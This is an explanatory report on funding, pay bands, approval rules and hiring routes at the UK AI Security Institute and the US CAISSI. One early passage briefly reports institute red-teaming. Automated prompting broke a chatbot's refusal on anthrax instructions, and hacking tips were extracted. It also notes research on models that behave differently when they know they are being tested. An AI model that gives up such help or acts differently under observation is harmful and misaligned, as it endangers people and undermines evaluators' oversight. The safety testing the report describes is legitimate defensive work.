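# Pay and recruitment at the UK AI Safety Institute and in US federal AI roles

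## The two institutes and the money they have for staff

The AI Security Institute (AISI) in the United Kingdom and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the United States are small government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISSI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. Both bodies date from 2023, and both need specialists who are also wanted by the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs pay far more than either government. The two governments differ in how they set pay, how they find and appoint people, and how much money they have for staff.

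### What the institutes do

Neither institute can order a company to hand over a model or hold one back. They rely on voluntary agreements with the companies for access. In Britain these date from May 2023, when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to promise access to new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that British officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. The companies would not consider it, and the officials dropped the request once it was clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface.

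CAISSI works on the same basis. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks, which include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign systems. One recent assessment covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

AISI's testing is itself research. A New York Times reporter watched four of its experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The chatbot refused when they asked directly, so they used a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts until the safeguards failed. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Colleagues measure how far a model gets through a 32-step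 attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. They also study whether models recognise that they are being tested and then behave differently.

The people who design these experiments have to do so without knowing how the companies trained the model. Until AISI began, only the AI companies did this kind of testing, so most people with experience of it worked for them. AISI hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But at the start of 2025, according to TIME, it had neither the expertise nor the infrastructure to search a frontier model's weights for dangers, even if a company had let it.

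### Names and dates

The British government set up a task force in April 2023, modelled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce, under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November 2023, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. Hogarth was still the institute's chair in May 2026, although the governing party had changed since his appointment.

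The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute at about the same time as the British one, and in August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release. On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the center stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary agreements.

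The center's current name dates from the second half of 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had that title by 30 September 2026. By November, after several changes of director, the center had no permanent head.

### Terms for jobs and pay

A civil service grade is a rank that sets a job's level of responsibility and its pay range. The General Schedule (GS) is the standard US federal pay scale, with grades 1 to 15 and a legal cap on pay. Federal agencies normally have to rank applicants and give preference to some, mainly military veterans. Direct-hire authority lets agencies skip those steps and appoint any qualified applicant.

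A secondment is a temporary posting in which a person works for one organisation while still employed by another, such as a university lecturer who works at a ministry for a year. Equity means shares or share options in a company. It is often the largest part of pay at a frontier lab, and governments cannot offer it.

### The budgets

Most published comparisons of the two budgets use a lump sum for the British institute and an annual figure for the American one, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

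AISI began with £100 million. TIME put that at around ten times the American institute's budget, but did not give the period it covered. The next large sum came in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set UK government departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for AISI, out of £2 billion for the government's AI plan. The £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30, according to Highways Magazine, so AISI's share would be about £60 million a year if spread evenly.

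In May 2026 The New York Times put the British institute's funding at £360 million (about $480 million) and the American center's funding for that year at roughly $10 million. The newspaper did not say what period the British figure covers, but it is almost certainly more than one year, so the 48-to-1 ratio between the two figures probably overstates the difference in annual funding.

More followed in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI an additional £120 million, again with no period. It was part of a package that Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. (The £240 million and the £120 million happen to add up to £360 million. The newspaper printed its figure five months before the Treasury's announcement, however, so it presumably reached the number some other way.)

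*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on 8 November 2026, puts CAISSI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. That implies about $80 million a year for AISI, or £60 million at the exchange rate in the New York Times article, which matches the annual average of the four-year Spending Review settlement. If the Treasury spreads the extra £120 million over the same four years, AISI will have £90 million a year and the ratio will be closer to twelve to one.

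The statement that Congress attached to the fiscal 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "up to $10,000,000" for work through the American center. Some accounts give the American figure as $55 million, but that is the minimum ("no less than $55,000,000") for all of NIST's AI research and measurement science. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that wrote to Congress with 25 other organisations to ask for more money, read the text the same way. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly different figures for fiscal 2026, with $56 million and 93 posts for all the agency's AI work and $11 million as the center's base.

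For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress to raise the center's budget to $27 million and add 34 posts. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by NIST's budget office, gives $28 million, apparently because it counts an inflation adjustment for the whole AI programme. NIST expected the extra money to double the center's published evaluations of frontier models in 2027, from four to eight. By August 2026, however, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped releasing its reports.

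### NIST's shortage of money

NIST, the center's parent agency, has been short of money for as long as the center has existed. Government Executive's *Can NIST get it all done?* reports that in January 2024, when NIST had about 3,400 staff and a budget of just over $1.6 billion, four senators asked for $10 million to launch the new institute. Congress provided the money but, as Robusto points out in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*, cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10 per cent in the same fiscal year.

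The cut directly affected staffing. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring, reduced its numbers of students and postdoctoral researchers, and scaled back some programmes (Taylor, 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). The new institute, which had to recruit quickly and compete with the richest employers in the field, therefore began in an agency with a hiring freeze.

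The American institute also started in buildings that were in poor repair. At the same hearing Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the backlog of repairs was damaging morale and putting some staff "in real danger". TIME described the institute's offices, in Maryland and Colorado, as mouldy. Congress raised NIST's maintenance money from $87.8 million in fiscal 2025 to $128 million in fiscal 2026, but the administration's request for 2027 would return it to $87.8 million, of which $53.8 million would go on annual operating costs.

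For fiscal 2025, NIST requested an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. More than 90 groups supported the request, including OpenAI and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Senate's appropriations committee agreed to the full increase, while the House proposed a NIST budget $83.5 million below the agency's request. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that broadly carries on the previous year's funding, and NIST did not get the increase.

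For fiscal 2026, the administration wanted to cut $150 million from NIST's research and standards work. Congress rejected the cut and gave the agency $1.847 billion, up from $1.157 billion the year before, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. But $663 million of the new total was earmarks, which are sums that members of Congress direct to particular outside projects. Without earmarks, NIST's funding rose only to $1.184 billion, and the money for its own laboratory programmes fell from $857 million to $844 million, according to figures from Gates and Szakal.

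The request for 2027 would cut the laboratories' funding to $729 million, and the House's draft would give them $725 million. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the request spares only two programmes from cuts and would enlarge only one of them, artificial intelligence. Even companies whose models the center tests want it to have more money. OpenAI, for example, had asked policymakers by August to give the center more funding and support. Congress had still not settled the funding at the start of December 2026, two months into the fiscal year.

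### How many researchers $10 million could employ

NIST's plan for the 34 new posts budgets a salary of $143,913 a year for most of the scientists and engineers and $169,279 for the more senior ones. Across the same posts, benefits such as pensions and health insurance add about 37 per cent to salaries ($1.372 million on $3.711 million). A researcher therefore costs about $197,000 a year in the lower band and about $232,000 in the higher one.

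Researchers also need computers, equipment and outside contractors. NIST asked for $16.05 million to support the 34 posts, or $472,000 each. It assumed that hiring delays would save a quarter of the first year's salaries. The last row of the table is hypothetical.

| Assumed cost per head | What it covers | People for $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $197,000 | Salary and benefits, lower band | 50 |
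| $232,000 | Salary and benefits, higher band | 43 |
| $472,000 | A new post with its share of computing, equipment and contracts | 21 |
| $1,000,000 | A researcher at a million dollars a year, nothing else | 10 |

If the center spent all its money on staff, it could employ between 43 and 50 researchers at NIST's rates, but it would have nothing left for the resources they need to do their work. By the agency's own estimate of what a post requires, it could employ about 21. Raising salaries to compete for staff would quickly reduce that number.

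The same division for AISI gives a very different result. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, so £60 million a year comes to about £600,000 per employee, several times what the institute pays a researcher. Most of its money must go on other things. It could pay its present staff much more without running out, but the rules on public pay prevent this. CAISI has such rules too, but even if Congress lifted them, it would soon run short with $10 million.

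## How the UK institute sets pay and recruits researchers

When Ian Hogarth became chair of the British task force in June 2023, the department that housed it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants. He was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience and had paused his PhD in April to join. Hogarth described the hiring that followed in four public progress reports. They are the fullest record of the early months, but each one also asked readers to apply for jobs, so he had good reason to make the team sound impressive.

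### Hiring since 2023

On 7 September 2023, after 11 weeks of work, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported that its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. Some had worked at DeepMind or Microsoft, others at research groups such as Redwood Research. Its second report, on 30 October, put the total at 150 years (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, gave the first head count in February 2024, reporting 23 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the number at over 30 in May. By August 2025, the institute's job advert *Research Director* (2025) mentioned a technical team of 100.

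Growth seems to have slowed after that. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still listed "100+ technical staff". It listed the policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the usual figure of about 100 employees probably leaves them out. If so, AISI spends less per employee than dividing its spending by 100 suggests.

Hogarth's main measure of progress in the first months was the team's combined years of frontier AI experience. If the 168 years he reported in February 2024 belonged to the 23 researchers he counted, they averaged about seven years each. That is a long time in this field, and the measure does show that AISI was not filling its posts with new graduates. But a few veterans or many beginners can raise a total by the same amount, and the reports did not define "frontier AI" or explain how they counted part-time staff. Years in the field also don't show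 whether someone can design a good test. The total rose by only 18 between November and January, and a single senior recruit could account for much of that. Geoffrey Irving, whose appointment Hogarth announced in the same report, had eight years in machine learning. The May report gave a head count but no total of years.

In October 2023 Hogarth called recruiting leading researchers the hardest problem he had faced. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. He added that the labs also attracted people with their prestige and the chance to learn from colleagues.

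AISI did have something to offer on the second point, because its researchers test models from several companies before release, whereas a lab's employees mostly work on their own company's models. The AI Security Institute's May 2026 advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, offered work on reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers) from more than one lab. AISI also promises plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish and freedom from pressure to ship products.

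The appeal to mission persuaded some people. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that the task force might hire good people but perhaps never someone like Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined seven months later. But Hogarth's reports name only the people who accepted and do not include a count of those who refused. The New York Times still described recruitment as a challenge in May 2026.

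AISI also needed people who knew how government worked. Its first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in mid-2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

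The AI Security Institute had few technical vacancies by October 2026. Its job board had eight listings that month, four of which only invited expressions of interest. On 23 November its *Careers* page showed no open technical roles, although the Treasury had promised more money the month before.

### How AISI makes up a salary

AISI pays its technical staff a civil service base salary plus a technical talent allowance. The allowance is taxed and paid like salary, but the employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of the base salary alone.

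Government departments usually pay technologists through the digital, data and technology (DDaT) framework, which allows higher pay for scarce technical skills. According to its adverts, AISI's research jobs fall outside that framework because they require deep expertise in frontier AI.

The institute has five levels for technical staff. The older base salaries in the table come from the AI Security Institute's October 2025 advert, *Research Scientist*, and the newer figures come from its *Expression of Interest* as of August 2026.

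| Level | Total pay | Base, October 2025 | Base, August 2026 | Allowance, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

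In October 2025 a researcher at level 7 received £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base and a £76,230 allowance. The employer's pension contribution was 28.97 per cent of the base, or about £19,900. On the full £145,000 it would have been about £42,000. Paying part of the salary as an allowance therefore saves the government about £22,000 a year on each researcher at this level and leaves the researcher with a smaller pension.

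The level-7 researcher earned slightly more than twice the £68,770 that an official on the same base would have earned without the allowance. At level 3, total pay was between 1.8 and 2.1 times the base. Levels 6 and 7 share a base, which suggests that people at both levels have the same civil service grade and that the larger allowance accounts for the whole difference in pay.

Between October 2025 and August 2026, base salaries rose by 8 to 12 per cent, but total pay stayed the same because AISI cut each allowance by the amount it added to the base. A new recruit at level 7 in August 2026 would have been paid the same £145,000 as one hired ten months earlier, with about £1,700 a year more in pension contributions. The civil service pay rises therefore did not bring the advertised salaries closer to those at the labs.

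Most recruits probably earn well below £145,000. In its May 2026 advert, the institute sought people with a record of high-quality research or engineering, and preferably experience in AI safety. The advert listed the full salary range, but the institute expected to hire at level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000), or perhaps level 5 for exceptional candidates.

These salaries are high for research staff in the British public sector. In October 2026 The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling* advertised a post at £96,000 to £115,000, roughly matching AISI's level 5. The Cabinet Office's *SCS pay 2025 Practitioner Guide* lists £155,000 as the bottom of the range that the government's pay review body recommended in 2025 for permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments. A level-7 AISI researcher earns within £10,000 of that minimum.

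Managers can still earn more than AISI's best-paid researchers. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) describes a job promoting and tracking AI use across departments, with a maximum salary £18,000 above level 7.

### The Treasury's approval of high salaries

When the task force began hiring, any central government appointment at £150,000 or more needed approval from the chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister who controls public spending. HM Treasury's *Guidance for approval of senior pay* (2023) counted allowances towards this threshold, so a department could not avoid needing approval by paying part of the salary as allowances. Ordinary pension contributions did not count.

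The rule made high salaries slow to arrange, though it did not cap them. The department's most senior official and its minister had to back the case, which then went through the Cabinet Office and Treasury officials to the chief secretary. Departments had to allow at least three weeks after the form reached the Treasury, and had to apply again if a candidate negotiated more than the minister had approved. A lab could presumably have made and improved an offer in that time.

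The threshold above which new salaries need a senior minister's approval has risen to £174,000. *FE colleges*, a briefing by the law firm Irwin Mitchell for colleges under the same rule, says the change applies to appointments from 26 June 2025. A Treasury spokesperson quoted by Markson (2025), in *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*, explained that the old threshold dated from 2017 and that average pay had risen since.

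A further change came in November 2025. If the chief secretary has already approved the pay for a post, a department can now give the next holder up to 5 per cent more without asking again. The previous limit was 2 per cent. For a post at £180,000, the maximum rise is now £9,000 instead of £3,600. The change is smaller than the headline of Civil Service World's *Departments get greater freedom to raise senior salaries without ministerial approval* implies. It does not apply to new posts above £174,000, and AISI would need such a post to make a researcher a much larger offer.

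A delegation, which is standing permission for an organisation to make a certain number of appointments above the threshold without separate approval, could help more. In 2023 the Treasury granted delegations only in exceptional circumstances and normally limited pay under them to £300,000. One of its typical examples, an organisation that had to hire several senior people quickly, fitted the task force well. HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025) no longer includes the £300,000 limit or the requirement for exceptional circumstances. But the Treasury expects applicants to compare their salaries with the lower quartile of private-sector pay, the level below which a quarter of comparable jobs pay. Even a successful application would therefore be unlikely to bring AISI's pay near that of the leading labs.

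AISI's ceiling of £145,000 is just under the old £150,000 threshold and was plausibly chosen so that ordinary hires would not need the chief secretary's approval, though no published statement from AISI or the Treasury confirms this. The old threshold does not explain why the ceiling was still £145,000 in August 2026, 14 months after the threshold rose. By then AISI could have paid £29,000 more without the chief secretary's approval, though other civil service pay controls may have prevented this. AISI may have wanted to limit the pay gap between researchers and other officials, or it may simply not have revised its bands.

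The five levels do not cover everyone. The August 2025 advert for a research director gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual pay for senior technical staff but said AISI would consider more for that post. The New York Times also reported that the £145,000 limit did not apply to senior leaders. Neither source gave a figure for the higher pay. In October 2026, AISI was again inviting expressions of interest in the director's role.

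Job adverts are a poor guide to the highest salaries. A department that advertises pay above the threshold without approval breaks the Treasury's rules, and the penalty can be up to five times the pay package. Even if the chief secretary agrees to a higher sum for an exceptional candidate, the department may not advertise it.

### Routes into the institute

The standard route is direct employment. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

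Civil service law requires appointments on merit after fair and open competition, which takes time. The Civil Service Commission's *supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes a pilot scheme that allowed exceptions for urgent specialist hires at AISI. In return, the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (director rank) and above. It has since extended the scheme to other organisations. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, said the scheme let the institute "compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Leung and the commission both had a stake in the pilot's success, but it did address slow hiring, a disadvantage that AISI could reduce without raising anyone's pay.

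Leung gave up a job leading OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI to join the government in October 2023. Irving also gave up a company job to join.

Academics could keep their university posts while working for AISI. Yarin Gal became research director in 2023 and remained an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, helped to plan the research for about six months and then went back to academic work and advocacy. Under such arrangements, recruits do not have to abandon a university career for a new and uncertain organisation, but AISI gets only part of their time, or all of it for a few months.

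Hogarth's reports describe only two people as secondees, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who founded the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on how the public can help govern new technology. They came to develop tests of AI's effects on society. In May 2024 AISI agreed with Canada to create ways for the two countries' institutes to exchange staff. AISI's adverts still mention secondments as a possibility.

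No frontier lab appears to have lent AISI any staff. The four progress reports mention former employees of AI companies but no one on loan from them. An unannounced loan is possible, but it would have fit poorly with the task force's argument that a neutral body had to do the testing so that companies were not "marking their own homework".

Under the Treasury's current guidance, a secondee whose private employer pays the whole salary needs no approval from the chief secretary, however high the salary is. If the public body refunds part of the salary, only that part counts towards the approval threshold. In the guidance's example, a secondee earns £250,000 and the public body refunds the employer £100,000, which is well under the threshold. A secondment from an AI lab would therefore have been an easy way round the pay rules, but a company's employee would have been inspecting that company's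 models or its rivals'.

AISI also worked with specialists at partner organisations, which gave it access to people with lab experience without having to fit them into a civil service pay band. It had 11 partners by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. One was the security firm Trail of Bits, where Heidy Khlaaf led the work for the task force. Khlaaf had earlier led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI.

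### Visas, vetting and the San Francisco office

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Its other staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status in the UK. The exemption matters because much of the field's experience is in California.

Security vetting can still keep recruits from abroad out of particular jobs. Everyone needs a criminal record check and a basic check on identity and background. The next two levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the highest clearance AISI lists, usually requires ten. Requirements vary by role. The job advertised in October 2025, on a team that briefs government decision-makers about the future course of AI, required Security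 Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting. A researcher who had just moved from San Francisco could have got a visa for that job but would normally have failed the residence test.

In May 2024, AISI announced a San Francisco office for people who did not want to move. Hogarth wrote that people would soon be able to work for the institute in Silicon Valley, and promised to advertise jobs there. But all eight listings on the job board in October 2026 were in London, and in November the careers page offered London or government offices in six other British towns and cities. Staff can work remotely from abroad only occasionally.

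### Conflicts of interest and jobs after leaving

The task force called itself a start-up inside government, but its first report said that all its appointees had to follow the usual rules on conduct, including DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest. That policy matters more at AISI than in most of the civil service, because a researcher who recently left a lab may own shares in a company whose models the institute tests, and may hope to work there again.

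When staff leave, the standard business appointment rules allow the government to delay their move to a new employer or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues. The rules protect the confidential information that AI companies share with AISI, but they also make a job there less attractive. A researcher who accepts lower pay for two years, expecting to return to a lab, might have to return late or with restrictions.

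Senior staff, at least, can also do outside work during government service. Leung gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that the vice-chair role would run alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

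## How the US government sets pay and recruits AI staff

The American center has a higher base pay scale than AISI but, judging by its adverts, adds no allowance. Maximum pay is nearly the same: $197,200 at the center in 2026, and £145,000 at AISI, or about $193,000 at the May 2026 exchange rate.

### Grades, steps and the legal ceiling

An employee on the General Schedule has a grade, which reflects the level of the job, and one of ten steps within it, which rise mainly with length of service. The government adds a locality payment, a percentage that depends on pay levels in the area. For Washington in 2026 it is 33.94 per cent, according to *Salary Table 2026-DCB* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring and pay. Including that payment, the three grades that matter most for AI researchers pay as follows.

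| Grade | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-13 | $121,785 | $138,024 | $158,322 |
| GS-14 | $143,913 | $163,104 | $187,093 |
| GS-15 | $169,279 | $191,850 | $197,200 |

The last figure is the legal ceiling, which equals the salary at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees. Because of the ceiling, everyone at GS-15 from step 6 upwards earns the same. Without it, step 10 would pay about $220,000.

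The ceiling has more effect in San Francisco, where the center has its second office. The locality payment there is 46.34 per cent, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF*, so a GS-15 salary reaches the ceiling at step 3. The government recognises that hiring costs more in San Francisco, but it can't pay its most senior technical staff more there than in Washington.

NIST budgeted salaries for the center's proposed new researchers at the step 1 rates for GS-14 and GS-15 in Washington, so it planned to pay most of them the lowest salary for their grade.

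### NIST's pay bands and the center's adverts

NIST has its own pay system, which groups several grades into one band and links raises to performance. Band IV roughly covers GS-13 and GS-14, and band V corresponds to GS-15. This should make it easier to start a strong candidate on a high salary, but it does not raise the maximum salary.

In December 2025 the center was hiring an AI research scientist to design evaluations of AI systems in real use, for example in workplaces. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* lists the salary as $120,579 to $195,200, across bands IV and V. Apparently the same post was advertised again in February at $121,785 to $197,200 (FreshGovJobs' *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems*, 2026). The center offered the same range for a job on the team that works with the labs to test models before release (FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*). That range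 runs from step 1 of GS-13 in Washington to the legal ceiling.

In its full advert for the research scientist on the government's jobs site, NIST asked for a record of peer-reviewed research and at least a year of specialised experience. A degree did not count towards the requirements. Applicants could submit a résumé of up to two pages and had to pass a drug test. The form also included four optional essay questions, and applicants had to certify that they had not used a chatbot to answer them.

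### Ways to pay more

Agencies can add to a salary in several ways. They can use special rates, which are higher pay scales for hard-to-fill occupations, though the same ceiling applies. Mahmood (2026) describes several others in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. An agency can give an employee an award of up to $10,000, or $25,000 with OPM's approval. It can also pay annual bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval.

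Salary, awards and bonuses together may not exceed the top rate of the Executive Schedule, which is $253,100 in 2026. For a researcher on $197,200, a 25 per cent bonus brings the total to $246,500. A 50 per cent bonus, which needs OPM's approval, would bring it to $295,800, but the limit would cut that to $253,100, only $6,600 more than with the smaller bonus. Staff on lower salaries can gain more from the 50 per cent bonus. Someone on $143,913 could receive about $216,000 in total.

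Critical-position pay could make a real difference to senior recruits, because OPM can use it to let particular jobs pay more than the normal maximum. Mahmood suggests that OPM extend it to certain AI roles.

There is no public evidence that the center has used any of these exceptions. The research scientist advert mentions NIST's "excellent HR flexibilities" but not a recruitment bonus. A manager could still offer one during negotiations, but it would have to come out of the center's small budget.

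### Hiring routes

The traditional "rule of three" in ordinary competitive hiring requires managers to choose from the three highest-ranked candidates, after eligible veterans have moved up the list. This protects against favouritism, but it can leave the manager's preferred candidate off the shortlist.

Direct-hire authority lifts these restrictions, but according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, an agency must still advertise publicly and give priority to well-qualified federal employees who have lost their jobs elsewhere. OPM grants the authority when there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. In December 2023 it granted the authority for AI jobs from GS-9 to GS-15 across the government, to support President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the authority runs until the end of 2028.

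The center used direct-hire authority for its research scientist. Mahmood thinks this authority makes it easier to choose among candidates but does little to attract them.

The excepted service is a group of federal jobs outside the competitive system. Agencies could use one of its hiring authorities to appoint people for up to four years to carry out the Biden order. Some jobs in the competitive system also have fixed terms. The center's research scientist, for instance, would have had a temporary appointment that NIST could extend to four years without advertising the job again.

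Some people work at NIST without becoming federal employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, mentioned guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs. NIST also pays universities to supply research staff. A consortium of universities advertised one such job, for an AI computer scientist at NIST's Maryland campus, at $80,000 to $150,000 (SURA's *NIST PREP AI Computer Scientist*). This is less than the center pays its own staff.

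The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres lend employees to an agency and share the cost. Companies, including frontier labs, can't lend staff this way. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the legal research institute LawAI, compares this route with others, such as appointing a company's employee as an expert or consultant. Someone appointed that way may not do work that regular employees already do, which could rule out much of the routine testing at the center.

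Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, according to LawAI. A Secret-level security clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret one can take more than a year. Only US citizens can get either, and a significant share of AI experts in the United States are not citizens. The center requires all its employees to be citizens, even those who do unclassified work. AISI has no such rule for technical roles, so it has far more people to choose from.

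### The Homeland Security AI Corps

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried these methods on a larger scale in 2024. On 6 February it announced that it would hire 50 people for an AI Corps in the office of its chief information officer. The corps, which did not test frontier models, would apply AI to the department's own work, such as detecting fentanyl, investigating child sexual exploitation and delivering immigration services.

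Nextgov's *DHS launches hiring push for new AI Corps* reports that applicants needed neither government experience nor the long résumé federal agencies normally expected. They could work remotely, and DHS used direct hire. All the posts were at GS-15, with salaries of $123,000 to $191,900, according to Federal News Network. The upper figure was the legal maximum that year. Eric Hysen, DHS's chief AI officer, acknowledged that companies paid far more but expected the mission to attract people.

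By April DHS had received more than 3,000 applications, or about 60 for each post. In June it announced its first ten hires. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* gives their backgrounds. Six had already worked for federal agencies, and none came from a research job at a frontier lab. The other four included a consultant, a founder of health-care start-ups and a former manager of election and misinformation policy at YouTube.

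The corps attracted 3,000 applications while offering federal salaries, but this is weak evidence of how easily the center could fill its posts. DHS wanted people who could build and manage useful products, and many more people can do that than can design a test of whether a new model can help someone make a weapon. DHS does not appear to have published the corps's final size or what happened to the corps after the change of administration in January 2025.

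### The talent surge and the Tech Force

The AI Corps was part of a wider "talent surge" under the Biden order. The Executive Office of the President's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024) counted more than 150 hires between the end of October 2023 and the end of March 2024. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more by September 2025 and said they needed a further 350. Frazier's *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025) put the total hired by October 2024 at 250.

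These totals cover "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, programme managers and recruiters as well as computer scientists. About 30 per cent of the job adverts used direct hire. The White House conceded that the government could not match private pay for technical roles. It recommended more money and better recruiters, and OPM advised agencies on how to use bonuses the law already allowed.

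The Trump administration started its own programme, the US Tech Force, in December 2025, at the end of a year in which the government had lost more than 300,000 employees. It recruits mainly people early in their careers for terms of up to two years. Most join at GS-13 or GS-14, on about $130,000 to $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Recruits work on projects ranging from Treasury payment systems to defence programmes. LawAI's *US Tech Force* lists software engineering, cybersecurity and data analysis among the skills the programme recruits for, as well as AI. OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the first private-sector partners that OPM announced.

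More than 35,000 people expressed interest in Tech Force in the first month. OPM wanted 1,000 hires by the end of March 2026, but it only began offering candidates to agencies around April. In May it had hired about 200 people, ten of whom had started work. About 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Kupor, OPM's director, said the programme was "going really well".

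The delays seem to have come more from procedure than from pay. The Department of Energy's chief information officer said that agencies took too long to bring in recruits even after Tech Force had found them. Pete Waterman, who runs a federal programme for approving cloud services, wrote in an August post that veterans' preference had made hiring difficult, and was then temporarily on administrative leave because of it. Direct hire would have removed that preference, so at least some Tech Force jobs presumably went through slower routes.

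Tech Force also has no automatic way to keep people after their terms end. The earlier US Digital Corps, a two-year fellowship for young technologists, led to a permanent federal job. In November, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill would give current fellows a faster path to a permanent job.

### Dismissals and changes of leadership

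Federal jobs used to offer security in return for lower pay. That security became harder to promise in February 2025, when the administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation (the number actually dismissed may differ). People appointed by direct hire normally serve a year's probation, and the US AI Safety Institute was barely a year old, so its recruits were particularly at risk. Frazier warned that the plan would leave the institute short of staff and make other experts hesitate to join the government.

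More recently, the center's research scientist advert warned that a recruit might have to serve a one-year trial period. NIST would then dismiss the recruit unless it certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. A researcher who left a lab for the center could therefore lose the new job after a year without doing anything wrong.

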